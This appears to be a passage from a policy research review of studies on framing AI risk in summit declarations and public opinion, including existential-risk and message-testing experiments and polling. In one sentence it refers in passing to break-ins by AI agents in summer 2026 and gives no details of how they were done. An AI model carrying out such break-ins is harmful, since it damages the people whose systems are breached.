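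This would also suggest that specific dangers are harder to agree on than general words, although the summit texts support that only in part.

To use this method to measure how a forum affects framing, a researcher would need many texts by the same government in different settings. Declarations are too short and have too many authors, so national speeches at the UN would work better.

Published measurements of forum texts, such as the Center on International Cooperation's tally of Assembly speeches and Bitter's figure for G7 commitments, mostly track how much attention AI receives. Neither separates concern about runaway systems from concern about unequal access. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply methods like Guo and Zhang's to a large set of G7, G20, UN or summit documents.

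### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics of the Bletchley agenda feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people, in the United States in February, May and June 2024 and in Britain in May 2024.

In one experiment, people were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a different topic: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years,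 and how large their impact would be.

People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, whereas distraction would be expected to lower that rating. This second effect was smaller and not statistically reliable in the third experiment. Every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

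One result in the second experiment went the other way. Readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 predictions, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values. The adjusted p-value for this result was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no reliable effect on the same question.

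This is good evidence against a large and immediate distraction effect on individuals. It doesn't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over months of news coverage. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and they answered soon after reading. They also didn't have to rate one danger lower in order to rate another higher.

Governments have less freedom, because each institute has a limited budget and each declaration a limited length. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The texts themselves give mixed evidence. Governments at Bletchley named catastrophic and present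 harms together, whereas the signatories of the Paris Call left present harms out.

### Security messages and economic messages

No published experiment seems to have presented the same AI rule to some people as a security measure and to others as an economic one and then compared support for it, though several studies come close.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of fifteen questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons had a modest effect, strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about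 existential risk came last.

An economic message therefore beat a security one, but the economic message was about losing work. Governments with an economic agenda usually write about growth, investment and access, and none of the six themes covered those. The method also produces only a ranking, so a message can come last and still persuade many people, and a compelling message doesn't necessarily increase support for a particular law. Each theme had three messages, so one bad message could lower its score a lot, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health.

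Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public for AI regulation, and several of them work for campaigning or communications organisations. That does not invalidate their survey, but outsiders should repeat it, particularly since the results may have changed. They argue that people respond to dangers they can picture and relate to their own lives, and that runaway AI was too abstract in 2025. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave the public real examples, so existential risk might be a more effective framing now.

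*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries. Researchers showed people hypothetical AI regulations with varying features and estimated how much each feature affected support. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI used in workplaces or policing and stronger for military AI.

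The researchers changed the use of AI, not just its description, so the result has two possible explanations. A military setting may make people more willing to accept international control, or people may sensibly think that weapons need international rules more than recruitment software does, whatever the framing.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked American voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is mildly surprising if one expects the word "security" to win support. However, the questions described different policies and used different formats. In some, people chose between two positions, while in others they said only whether they supported one. The institute also has its own policy aims. Its highest figures, such as 86 per cent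 for a guaranteed off switch, come from agree-or-disagree statements, which tend to attract agreement.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) covered both agendas in one question, because falling behind China is both an economic and a security worry. Most American voters preferred rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI. The question measured a trade-off rather than a framing effect. An older survey by the AI governance research centre GovAI, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, included an experiment on messages about an arms race. Its heading recommends that people who want to communicate the dangers explain the policy trade-offs.

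Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but it deals with AI's economic effects and why they have not divided voters more sharply.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe one rule, such as compulsory testing before release, to three groups, keeping its cost and wording the same. One group would read that the rule protects the country from attack, another that it gives businesses confidence to use AI, and the third would read no justification. The Hiroshima reporting framework would make a realistic example because it has been presented in both ways.

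### From survey respondents to diplomats

Even a perfect experiment on the public would provide little direct evidence of how a communiqué gets its wording. Survey participants read a frame that someone else has written, whereas diplomats help to write one, on instructions from their capitals and knowing that other delegations will try to change it. An official may find a warning convincing and still delete it because a minister told her to. The deletion would then look like a framing effect in the final text, although her opinion had not changed.

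Framing effects also depend on how familiar people are with the subject. For many participants, five headlines are a noticeable share of what they have recently read about AI, while a negotiator has usually heard the competing accounts already. Framing can affect experts too, but an experiment on the general public can't show how strongly.

Public opinion could still influence negotiators through elected leaders. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that this route is weak when voters do not prioritize an issue, because officials, institutions and interest groups then have more influence on policy. In their earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. The summer of 2026 may have changed that ranking. If it did, leaders had more reason to care how the public would read a declaration, and this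 could have affected the Paris Call even if no diplomat responded to a frame.

Studies of officials would be more useful. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of local American policymakers, in 2022 and 2023, about AI's effects and how to regulate it. The surveys show that researchers can question officials separately from the public, but local officials do not negotiate international texts, and both surveys predate most of the declarations.

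Researchers could run a mock negotiation with serving or retired diplomats. Every team would receive the same facts about an AI incident and the same national instructions. Half would meet as a council on economic cooperation and half as a security council, and each group would have a day to agree on a one-page statement. With enough teams, researchers could separate the effect of the setting from the effects of the incident and each government's prior views, which are never separated at real summits. The participants would know that their statement had no real consequences, so they might accept wording that a real government would refuse.
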